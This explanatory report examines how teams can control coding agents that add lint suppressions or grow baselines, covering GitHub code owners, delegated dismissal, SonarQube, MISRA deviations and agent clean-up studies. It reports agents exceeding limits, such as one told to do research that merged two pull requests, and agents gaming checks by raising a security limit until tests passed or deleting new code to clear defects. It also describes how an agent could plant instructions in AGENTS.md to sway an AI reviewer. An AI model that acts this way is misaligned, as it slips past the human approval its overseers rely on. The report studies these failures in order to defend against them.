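Instructions alone do not stop an agent that changes the baseline from also approving the change. One agent at Bashi AI was told to do research and take no action, but it merged two pull requests. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) also found that agents broke stated approval rules in simulated workplaces.

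### An owner for the baseline file

GitHub's *About code owners* describes a file called `CODEOWNERS`, which makes people or teams responsible for parts of a project. The shop could protect its ESLint baseline with two lines:

```
/eslint-suppressions.json   @shop/quality
/.github/CODEOWNERS         @shop/quality
```

GitHub will now request a review from the quality team for any pull request that changes the baseline. The team's approval is optional unless an administrator turns on a further setting, which requires approval from at least one member.

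GitHub reads the owners list from the branch that the change will merge into, so an agent cannot escape the rule by deleting the first line in the same pull request. Because of the second line, the agent would also need the quality team's approval to delete the first line in an earlier pull request. The last matching pattern applies, so if somebody adds `*.json @shop/frontend` at the bottom, the frontend team becomes the owner of the baseline.

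Copilot, GitHub's AI assistant, can also review pull requests, but it follows the opposite rule. According to GitHub, it reads a project's instruction files from the branch under review. An agent could write in `AGENTS.md` that baseline increases are routine in this project, and Copilot would read this while reviewing the same change.

Code ownership has two weaknesses as a control on exceptions. An agent that writes a suppression comment in `checkout.js` does not change the baseline file, so GitHub does not request a review from the quality team. GitHub also requires the same approval whether a count in the baseline rises or falls. If a tool lowers the counts after every repair, the owners have to approve those harmless changes too, and a team that approves 20 reductions for every increase may stop looking for increases.

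### Permissions, reasons and limits

Dismissing an alert in GitHub's code scanning has much the same effect as adding it to a baseline. GitHub's *Delegated alert dismissal* describes an optional approval step in which developers can only request a dismissal, and the organisation's owners or security managers decide. Each request needs a comment with a reason and appears in the audit log, according to GitHub's *Delegated alert dismissal for code scanning and secret scanning* (2025). Alerts dismissed before the team turned the feature on stay dismissed.

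Owners and security managers can still dismiss alerts without asking anyone, so an agent that uses one of their accounts can fill the first three roles by itself.

The extra step takes time. GitHub's *Enabling delegated alert dismissal for code scanning* warns of friction and advises teams to have enough security managers to answer requests regularly. Defra, the UK government's environment department, has developers post a link and a brief explanation in a chat channel, and its support team approves the request if it can.

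SonarQube requires a permission to accept an issue, rather than a second person's approval. According to SonarSource's *Editing issues*, anyone with the "Administer Issues" permission in version 2026.5 can mark an issue as accepted, meaning that the team will fix it later. SonarQube then excludes the issue from its ratings and updates the gate's result. A user can accept many issues at once, and the manual's illustration shows 130 selected. System administrators choose which permissions people get in new projects, according to SonarSource's *Managing permissions*.

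For C, C++ and Objective-C, a team can also enable `sonar-resolve`, a code comment that accepts an issue. The comment must include a reason, such as "just because I can" in the manual's example.

Salesforce's *Suppress Violations* shows how to attach both a reason and a maximum to a suppression. For the shop, an entry might look like this:

```yaml
"src/checkout.js":
  - rule_selector: "eslint:no-var"
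    max_suppressed_violations: 40
    reason: "Old code, replacement planned"
```

The checker hides up to 40 uses of `var` in the file and reports any beyond that. Salesforce recommends both fields but requires neither. A maximum of `null` means no limit.

thailint is a linter aimed at code written by AI. According to thailint's *Lazy Ignores Linter*, it reports any suppression comment that has no matching justification at the top of the file. The error message tells the agent not to add one without a human reviewer's explicit permission. But thailint only checks that the justification exists, so an agent can write one itself and pass.

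| Control | On by default? | Reason required? | Can an agent approve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval by GitHub's code owners | No | No | Yes, through an owner's account |
| GitHub's delegated dismissal | No | Yes | Yes, through an account with the right to decide |
| Accepting issues in SonarQube | Yes, with the permission | No | No separate approval step |
| `sonar-resolve` | No | Yes | Depends on who reviews the code change |
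| Salesforce's suppressions | Yes | No | No separate approval step |
| thailint's justifications | Yes, for teams that run thailint | Yes | thailint does not check who approved |

None of these controls can distinguish a person from an agent using that person's account. Manji therefore recommends giving agents their own accounts and listing only people as code owners. Separate accounts alone are not enough, because a GitHub account that can open pull requests can also approve other people's.

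### How safety-critical projects approve exceptions

Companies that write critical software in C, such as engine control programs for cars, often follow the MISRA guidelines. MISRA (2020) uses the word "deviation" for a violation that somebody has formally approved. Each guideline is mandatory, required or advisory. Teams may never violate a mandatory guideline, and any violation of a required one must be approved as a deviation. Violations of advisory guidelines don't need that approval, but the team still has to identify them. The customer and the supplier can agree at the start to make some guidelines stricter.

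A deviation record should contain:

- the guideline that the code violates
- the circumstances in which the violation is acceptable
- the reason for it
- background on the context and the programming language
- requirements, including any risk assessment and precautions

The team must also be able to find every place where the deviation applies. Developers may not deviate just for convenience, or when they could reasonably write the code another way. A designated technical authority must approve the deviation. MISRA describes approvers as staff whose skills and experience the supplier must document, so an agent is unlikely to qualify.

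MISRA's sample deviation record concerns a program that multiplies two 16-bit numbers. To follow the guideline, the programmers had to convert the numbers to 32 bits first, but their compiler then produced a routine that could take 100 processor cycles instead of an instruction that takes one. The delay put the vehicle's emissions target at risk. The team considered a faster clock, a different processor (about $250,000), another compiler and a rewritten library routine, and recorded why it rejected each. The software team leader raised the deviation on 14 March 2015, and the engineering director approved it on 12 April.

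The four weeks are part of an illustration, not evidence of how long approval takes. But no company could do this separately for each of 1,000 uses of `var`, and MISRA does not expect it to. One record can cover many similar violations if it lists where they occur. Teams can also agree in advance on "permits", which describe common situations where a deviation is justified and supply much of the text for each record. The main difference from a generated baseline is that somebody has examined the reason for the deviation and its consequences.

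Even the sample has a small mistake, since the record's number is D_00102 but the comment next to the code refers to R_00102. A program could catch mistakes like this. Qt's *MISRA® Compliance Checking Guide* describes a checker that teams can set up to make sure every violation refers to a permit.

MISRA treats legacy code as a form of "adopted code", meaning code from outside the current project. It accepts one of the main arguments for delta-only monitoring, that rewriting code with a good track record may introduce more faults than it removes. But it still requires someone to review every old violation to make sure that it does not compromise the system. The team may apply looser categories to the old code than to the new, which means more violations to review. It can never claim compliance for code that breaks a guideline MISRA itself classes as mandatory.

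A deviation record for the `exec` line in the shop's `exportReport` function would list the violation as acceptable as long as the report's name is fixed text in the program. When an agent later connects the function to a web page, a reviewer who has the record can see that this condition no longer holds. ESLint's baseline would contain only a file, a rule and a count. But the condition helps only if somebody reads it at the right moment, since no ordinary checker would compare it with the agent's change.

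### How carefully people look

Nobody seems to have measured how carefully people review changes to a baseline. Such a change gives them little to go on:

```diff
- "no-var": { "count": 40 }
+ "no-var": { "count": 52 }
```

A reviewer can see that the project now accepts 12 more uses of `var` in this file, but not where they are or why the agent kept them. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports the same complaint from practitioners about agents' code in general. They say they have to reconstruct the purpose of a change because no human author worked it out and could explain it.

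Many of agents' pull requests get no visible human review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 of them in popular GitHub projects and found that people took part in the recorded review of 15.9%. The rest had no recorded review or only reviews by agents, though a maintainer may read a change without leaving a comment. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) checked 717 pull requests by hand and found that 15.4% of the merged ones had needed explicit involvement by a reviewer.

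When people do review, they may be careful. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study by Zhong and colleagues of 278,790 review conversations, in which people went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code.

Reviewers may become less careful as they review more of agents' pull requests. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten such pull requests in 2025. Between the first and last tenths of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. In the same projects, the approval rate for pull requests written by people fell over roughly the same months, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

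Yu and colleagues favour the explanation that reviewers got used to approving, but they cannot rule out that the agents improved. The drop in comments fits both explanations, because better code also gives a reviewer less to comment on. A reviewer's experience predicted approval more strongly than the calendar date did, which is better evidence for their view. But every reviewer gains experience as time passes, so the two effects are hard to separate.

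### A person or a second agent

People may not be able to keep up with approvals. Suppose the shop's agents try to merge 50 changes a day, each a single commit. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, 7.5% to 14.8% of commits introduced issues, and those commits introduced about 17 each on average. At those rates, the agents would produce about 64 to 126 new violations a day. If a person spent 10 to 20 minutes on each, as at Tencent, reading one day's violations would take 11 to 42 hours.

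Most of these would be minor faults that take far less time to judge, and a gate makes agents fix many of them first. If agents fixed nine in ten and requested exceptions for the rest, careful approval would take one to four hours a day. People can therefore approve every exception properly only if agents request few.

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) cites a mid-sized company where managers told developers to double their output with AI. The amount of code to review also doubled, and AI review largely replaced human review. The paper also cites researchers who announce the end of code review, and others who want AI to support human reviewers or want reviewers to be required to engage critically.

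Since September 2026, Copilot's approval can count towards the number of approvals that a project on GitHub requires (GitHub, *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). This is off by default, and administrators can restrict it to certain file paths. A few days earlier, GitHub (2026) had announced that Copilot can automatically review pull requests by bots, including Copilot's own coding agent. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, call it "closed-loop AI review" when agents both write and review a change, whether or not a person also looks at it.

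GitHub's announcement leaves open whether Copilot's approval can count for a change that Copilot wrote. GitHub does say that a person who asks Copilot to create a pull request may approve it, but that this approval does not count towards the required number.

There is some evidence that a second agent would catch real mistakes, since the agents that Sun and colleagues tested recognised about 70% of the flaws in their own code when asked. But adding more reviewers of the same kind may not do much to catch the other 30%. Two reviewers that made independent mistakes would both miss only 9% of the flaws (0.3 × 0.3), but even ten reviewers would miss 30% if they all missed the same ones. Copies of one model with the same instructions are presumably somewhere in between.

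Human approval is not always independent either. One of Bashi AI's engineers usually reads a good part of a change but not every line. Review agents read the code, run the tests and draft the review, and the engineer checks their findings before posting the review. Manji points out that a person who works this way may miss whatever the agents missed.

Both engineers said that their reviews had mattered when they tested a change against something outside it, such as real data or boundary values, and that reading the change by itself had added little. When a baseline grows from 40 violations to 52, the reviewer should therefore look up the 12 new violations and what they affect, instead of just approving the new count. An agent can do much of that work, and for `var` its approval is probably enough, because a mistake does little harm. A person who understands the consequences should approve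 an exception for `eval` or `exec`. GitHub's path setting can separate the two cases only if the team keeps them in different files, and ESLint normally stores the whole baseline in one file.

### Who comes back later

The fourth role is the easiest to leave empty, because nothing breaks without it. The same engineer at Bashi AI approved two pull requests on the condition that somebody fix a figure that could wrongly pass as valid. GitHub recorded two ordinary approvals, and both changes were merged into the main branch before anyone had met the condition. The engineer later opened a separate pull request to fix one of them.

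An accepted issue in SonarQube is a similar promise to fix something later. So is a Salesforce suppression with the reason "replacement planned", but Salesforce's format has no field for a date. MISRA's list of what a deviation record should contain doesn't include an expiry date either, but the supplier must give these records to the customer at the end of the project, so someone outside the team receives them at least once.

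thailint's documentation recommends periodic reviews, and the linter reports justifications that no longer match any suppression. In the settings it suggests for legacy code, however, that check is off and the `legacy` folder is exempt from the linter altogether.

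## What can close the gaps, and at what cost?

A team has to show an old violation again before anyone will reconsider it. Several remedies do this, and they differ in which old violations they show and how many of those are harmless.

Suppose the shop's baseline records 1,000 violations. Of these, 100 break severe rules, such as those against `eval`, against commands that contain variables, and against `Math.random` in security code. The gate compares counts per file and, like GitHub's display, leaves out warnings on unchanged lines. In one month, agents edit 40 files that hold 400 of the recorded violations. The gate reports 50 new minor violations, which the agents fix, but it does not report five dangerous faults:

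- the `eval` call that runs a customer's formula, which replaced a harmless call in the same file
- the old `exec` line, which a new page has opened to visitors
- the database query that lost its safeguard, whose warning is on an unchanged line
- the predictable password reset link, which the team recorded when it turned on the rule
- the 150% discount, which breaks no rule

The numbers in the table are illustrative, and each violation counts once.

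| What the team adds to the gate | Warnings shown that month | Dangerous faults not shown |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 | 5 |
| A scan of the whole project | 1,051 | 1 |
| A fixed limit on the total | 51 | 4 |
| A full check of every edited file | 451 | 3 |
| Baseline entries that expire after a year | About 133 | Up to 5 that month, 2 after a year |
| No baseline for severe rules | 151 | 2 |
| Agents that clear the whole backlog | 1,051, most of them only to agents | 2, if every repair is right |

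### Scans, totals and edited files

A scan of the whole project shows the most, listing four of the five faults, but it also lists 997 other violations. The warning on the `exec` line is the same as it was when only the nightly job called that code. Facebook's developers ignored lists of 20 to 30 issues, so a list of 1,001 needs somebody whose job is to read it.

A scheduled check can also look for faults that no rule covers. In *Maintainability sensors for coding agents*, Böckeler describes having a language model periodically review the dashboard's security and its handling of personal data, including whether user names could reach the web page. A similar review might find that a 150% discount produces a negative total. When Böckeler ran a review of the code's structure twice, the second run found a problem that the first had missed, so one run without findings is weak evidence that the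 code has no faults.

Bernstein, a software project, checks test coverage (the share of the code that the tests run) both on changed lines and against a fixed reference. Under its *Coverage ratchet*, tests must cover at least 85% of the lines that a pull request changes, and coverage of the whole project must not fall below the highest level so far, which started at 77.51%. If coverage rises, a program opens a pull request to record the new level. Anyone who wants to lower the level has to edit the file that records it and justify the change in one line. Both checks only warn at first. The whole-project check runs after the merge, so it cannot block the change that caused a drop, and an incomplete test run can look like a drop.

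A fixed limit on total violations would expose the slow growth that re-baselining allows. In the example, the database query raises the total from 1,000 to 1,001. The resulting warning is useful, but it wouldn't show where the new violation is. If an agent had also replaced one `var` and nobody had lowered the limit, the total would have stayed at 1,000 and there would have been no warning.

Checking every edited file in full finds the `eval` call and the database query, because agents edited the files that contain them. It misses the `exec` line, because the agent wrote the new page in `routes.js` and never edited `reports.js`, where the line is. A team could extend the check to files whose functions the new code calls. Böckeler similarly suggests that code reviewers pay more attention when a change affects a file with ten or more callers.

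Reporting old violations in edited files is mainly a problem for small changes. An agent that adds a discount field to `checkout.js` would receive 40 old warnings about `var` along with those about its own two lines. A team can avoid most of this by showing the agent only the severe old violations, or by showing the old ones to the reviewer instead.

### Expiry dates and severe rules

An expiry date forces somebody to look at an entry even if nothing has happened to it. This would be a real change, since most exclusions in the security rules that Dhananjeyan and Kumaran studied were still in force after three years. But one command creates all 1,000 entries on the same day, and if they also expire together, they block everybody's work at once. If the expiry dates are spread over a year, about 83 entries expire each month, or four per working day.

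An exposed violation can stay hidden for up to a year before its entry expires, which is far too long for the `exec` line. Expiry also doesn't help with the database query, which never had an entry. If an agent can extend the dates itself, the system amounts to regenerating the baseline every year, so renewals need the same approval as new exceptions.

Of the options in the table, refusing to baseline severe rules gives the most benefit for the effort. The team fixes those 100 violations before it enforces the rules, as Google did with its most dependable checks. Somebody then replaces the `exec` line before any page can call it, and the agent's new `eval` call raises the count from zero to one, which the gate reports. If each violation takes 10 to 20 minutes to check, as at Tencent, checking them all takes 17 to 33 hours, plus repair time. The team would also have to stop filtering these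 rules by changed lines to catch the database query.

This remedy depends on knowing which rules are severe. The FFmpeg mistake from 2003 was harmless for seven years, until somebody refactored the code around it. A team will misjudge some violations like this one and leave them among the 900 in the baseline.

### What a repair by an agent costs

People adopted baselines because fixing old code was expensive. *CodeCureAgent* gives detailed figures on what it costs when an agent does the work.

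The system handles one SonarQube warning at a time. An agent reads the rule's documentation and the code around the warning, and searches for other code that uses the same parts. It then assesses whether the rule applies, whether the developer might have broken it on purpose, and whether the violation can be fixed without breaking the program. If the agent decides the warning is justified, a second agent writes a repair, in several files if necessary. Otherwise, the second agent adds a suppression, preferably one that covers a single line. If the build, the repeated scan or the tests fail, the agent receives the errors and tries again.

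Of 1,000 warnings, 968 ended with a change that passed all these checks. A researcher inspected 291 of them, one for each rule, and found the right result in 251 (86.3%). In 24 of the other 40, the agent had misjudged the warning, usually by dismissing a justified one as a false positive. In eight, it had judged the warning correctly but found no repair that passed the checks, and in the remaining eight, the repair passed every check but was still wrong.

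Without the checks, the system would have accepted 249 changes that failed at least one of them. Leaving out only the tests would have let in just nine. Either few repairs changed what the programs did, or the tests were too thin to show it, as tests for legacy code often are. Adjusting a repair to pass tests can also weaken it. For a warning about unpacking archives without a size limit, the agent added limits, and two tests failed. It then raised a limit until they passed, so a security setting depended on what happened to pass the tests.

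On average, each warning cost 2.9 cents in model usage and took 4.4 minutes. At those rates, the shop's 900 minor violations would cost $26 and take 66 hours of machine time. The study's Java projects had 95,083 warnings in total, which would cost about $2,800. Computing costs are no longer a reason to leave old violations alone.

But if 13.7% of the results are wrong, the shop gets about 123 bad repairs and suppressions, which somebody has to find. This estimate is as rough as the earlier one for wrong suppressions. A current model should make fewer errors, but people would still have to review its changes.

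### How much a list of violations helps

An agent can learn from a baseline which rules the code breaks and roughly where. Wynter's experiment with 31 planted defects shows how much such information helps with repairs, though on new code. In some of the 25 pull requests, a function had been renamed but other code still used the old name. In others, a data-handling module imported part of the web interface, or a new command lacked the test the project required.

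The three Claude models worked either alone or with the external checker's findings. Wynter first tested whether the defects were gone and the new files still contained code, then built the repaired versions and checked whether the features remained. The table gives the share of runs that passed both steps, and the number of runs, out of 125, in which the agent deleted or emptied a new file or undid a rename.

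| Model | Repaired alone | Repaired with findings | Removed alone | Removed with findings | Removed with findings but no deletion warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 (small) | 26% | 69% | 13 | 7 | 19 |
| Sonnet 5.5 (medium) | 46% | 90% | 31 | 2 | 29 |
| Fable 5.1 (large) | 45% | 93% | 44 | 0 | 17 |

The findings helped most with rules that an agent could not infer from the code. When the defect was visible in the code, the models repaired it in 44 of 45 runs without findings. For rules about a project's structure and required tests, each model repaired the defect in only 5 to 19 of 45 runs without findings but in 35 to 45 with them, so the hard part was evidently discovering the rule. The medium model with findings cost 17 cents per change and succeeded in twice as many runs as the large model without them, which cost 91 cents.

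A team that only counts violations during a clean-up will record such deletions as successes. The checker's warning about deleted files prevented most of them, but it did not cover smaller removals. In 21 Python repairs, the agent kept the file but deleted the new validation code inside it, because that code had caused the forbidden import. A team clearing a backlog therefore needs tests for the behaviour it wants to keep.

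Agents without a list also made unnecessary edits. On the five pull requests with no defect, they edited the code in 61 of 75 runs, and the large model removed the feature in another five runs. Their instructions may be part of the reason, since they had to review the whole change, while the agents with the checker only had to fix its findings.

In one case, a pull request had broken four calls to a function, and the checker reported only one of them. In four of five runs, the small model fixed that call and stopped. Without the checker, it repaired all four calls in every run. The larger models avoided the problem by giving the function a default value, which fixed every call at once. A delta-only gate reports none of the baseline violations, so an agent that treats its list as complete will leave them all unfixed.

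Wynter's company, which sells the checker, had configured it with the projects' rules, including the kinds that the planted defects broke. Nine free tools with no project-specific rules found 8 of the 31 defects. The defects were also new and in small pull requests, so the experiment does not show how well agents repair legacy code. An old function may have dozens of callers and no tests, and the person who understood it may have left.

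### Clean-ups at WhatsApp, Bloomberg and ByteDance

Companies have used AI to repair existing violations in their own products. *WhatsCode* (Mao, Kapus and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at WhatsApp that looked for 11 kinds of existing warnings. It gave a language model each warning with the surrounding code, then checked the model's fix with linters, the compiler and some of the tests, allowing up to five attempts. Developers merged more than 1,000 of the resulting changes.

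Developers merged between 9% and 100% of the unedited changes, depending on the kind of warning. The range was partly due to who reviewed them. A dedicated team merged 83% of the changes for an unsafe library in WhatsApp's Erlang code, while code owners scattered across the company merged 31% of those for a rule about how Android screens open. The code owners ignored many of the changes, which the system eventually abandoned and created again, so the same repair could count as several failures.

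The library campaign is a real example of refusing to tolerate a severe rule's old violations. It began with more than 3,000 uses of the library and aimed to remove all the problematic ones. The system produced 632 changes. Reviewers accepted 252 as they were, edited 312 before accepting them, and abandoned 68. The edits were mostly minor, such as formatting and names, but about half of the changes needed them, and people did the rare and difficult cases by hand.

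In *Pomona*, Williams, Evripiotis and colleagues (2026) describe a much slower clean-up at Bloomberg. Agents search a project for linter violations, TODO comments, dead code and missing tests, then sort the tasks by benefit and by how easy the repair would be to review. Each pull request handles one small task, such as fixing violations of one linter rule in one folder.

Over three months, one team received 39 of these pull requests and merged 32, 28 of them without adding any commits. Half of the 39 were closed within 2 hours and 14 minutes. Four of the seven rejected pull requests were duplicates, created because someone reran the tool before a colleague had reviewed the first version.

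The agents were told to change about 10 lines per pull request, but the median pull request changed 37 and the largest changed 168. The team responded by raising the limit to 100 lines and adding an automatic check that rejects anything larger.

*BitsAI-Fix* (Li, Long and colleagues, 2025) reports that engineers at ByteDance have accepted repairs for more than 12,000 linter issues. Developers get the suggestions while their changes are under review, so this was not a backlog clean-up in the same sense. The paper is useful mainly for its evidence on unnecessary edits. Models without special training made more edits than there were errors in 10 to 21% of test cases. After training that penalised extra edits, the rate for one model was 1.7%, with no loss of accuracy. In one production case, the system fixed a possible number overflow but also reworded an error message and added return statements,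 and the developer rejected the whole suggestion.

None of the three companies gives a figure for how often a merged repair later caused a fault. Mao and colleagues say they observed similar bug rates in AI-generated and human-written code but give no numbers. They also describe reviewers who approved AI changes as if the changes could not affect the program's behavior, even when the description indicated that they could.

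### Should agents clean up everything?

A wide clean-up can do more harm than the violations it removes. Some language models break messy code more often than clean code when they refactor it. *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans* (2026) compares refactorings of files that a quality measure rates as healthy or unhealthy. Five medium-sized models broke the tests in 28 to 63% of their attempts on unhealthy files, and their rates on healthy files were about 15 to 30% lower in relative terms. The risk depends heavily on the system, since Claude working as an agent made uniformly cautious changes and broke the tests in only about 5% of cases. Large refactorings also often need coordinated changes in dozens of files, which *SWE-Bench ProMax* (2026) describes as hard for agents to keep track of.

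Unnecessary changes make more work for reviewers even if nothing breaks. Of the 20 practitioners whom Jahan and colleagues interviewed, 12 had reverted, removed or corrected unnecessary changes made by an AI tool. Using agents as reviewers does not eliminate the extra work. In an exploratory analysis, *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that agents took more steps and read more text when they reviewed unhealthy code, but did not make more comments.

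A repair can also satisfy a rule and leave the code worse. Böckeler's limits on file and function length led the agent to split up parts of the web page, often usefully. But the agent then passed more and more values through a growing chain of small components. Böckeler worries that too many warnings could push an agent into repeated, over-engineered refactoring.

The benefits of a general clean-up are modest by comparison. Trivedi and Schmitt had agents clean three open-source projects, with tests after each module. The number of SonarQube issues fell from 7,605 to 1,852, though the agents declined to restructure a few of the largest pieces of code. Across all six projects in the study, agents working on cleaner code did not complete more tasks, but they processed about 7% less text. The saving depended on the kind of clean-up. On one task, replacing two very large functions with short ones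 that called named helpers reduced the text by 35%. On another, the clean-up had added helpers around the central code without simplifying it, and the agent processed 8% more text.

These are good reasons not to ask an agent to fix 1,000 violations at once, but much weaker reasons to avoid a steady supply of small repairs that developers review separately from new features. Bloomberg's reviewers could usually judge a repair quickly because it applied one rule in one place. General figures on agents' pull requests are also less alarming than the refactoring results. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) found that projects reverted 6.1% of the pull requests by OpenAI's Codex, about half the rate for people's, although few of these would have been clean-ups of old code.

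The pace of repair then depends on reviewers' time. When Williams and colleagues asked 12 Bloomberg engineers how many of these pull requests they would review, eight said two or three a week. Bloomberg counts replacing a `var` as two changed lines, one deleted and one added, so a 100-line limit allows 50 replacements per pull request. If all 900 of the shop's minor violations were uses of `var`, 18 pull requests would clear them, and one reviewer could finish those in six weeks at three a week. If each violation needed its own pull request, the same reviewer would need almost six years. A team in that position should repair the severe violations and the minor ones with a simple, repetitive fix, and leave the rest in the baseline until somebody has another reason to change the code.
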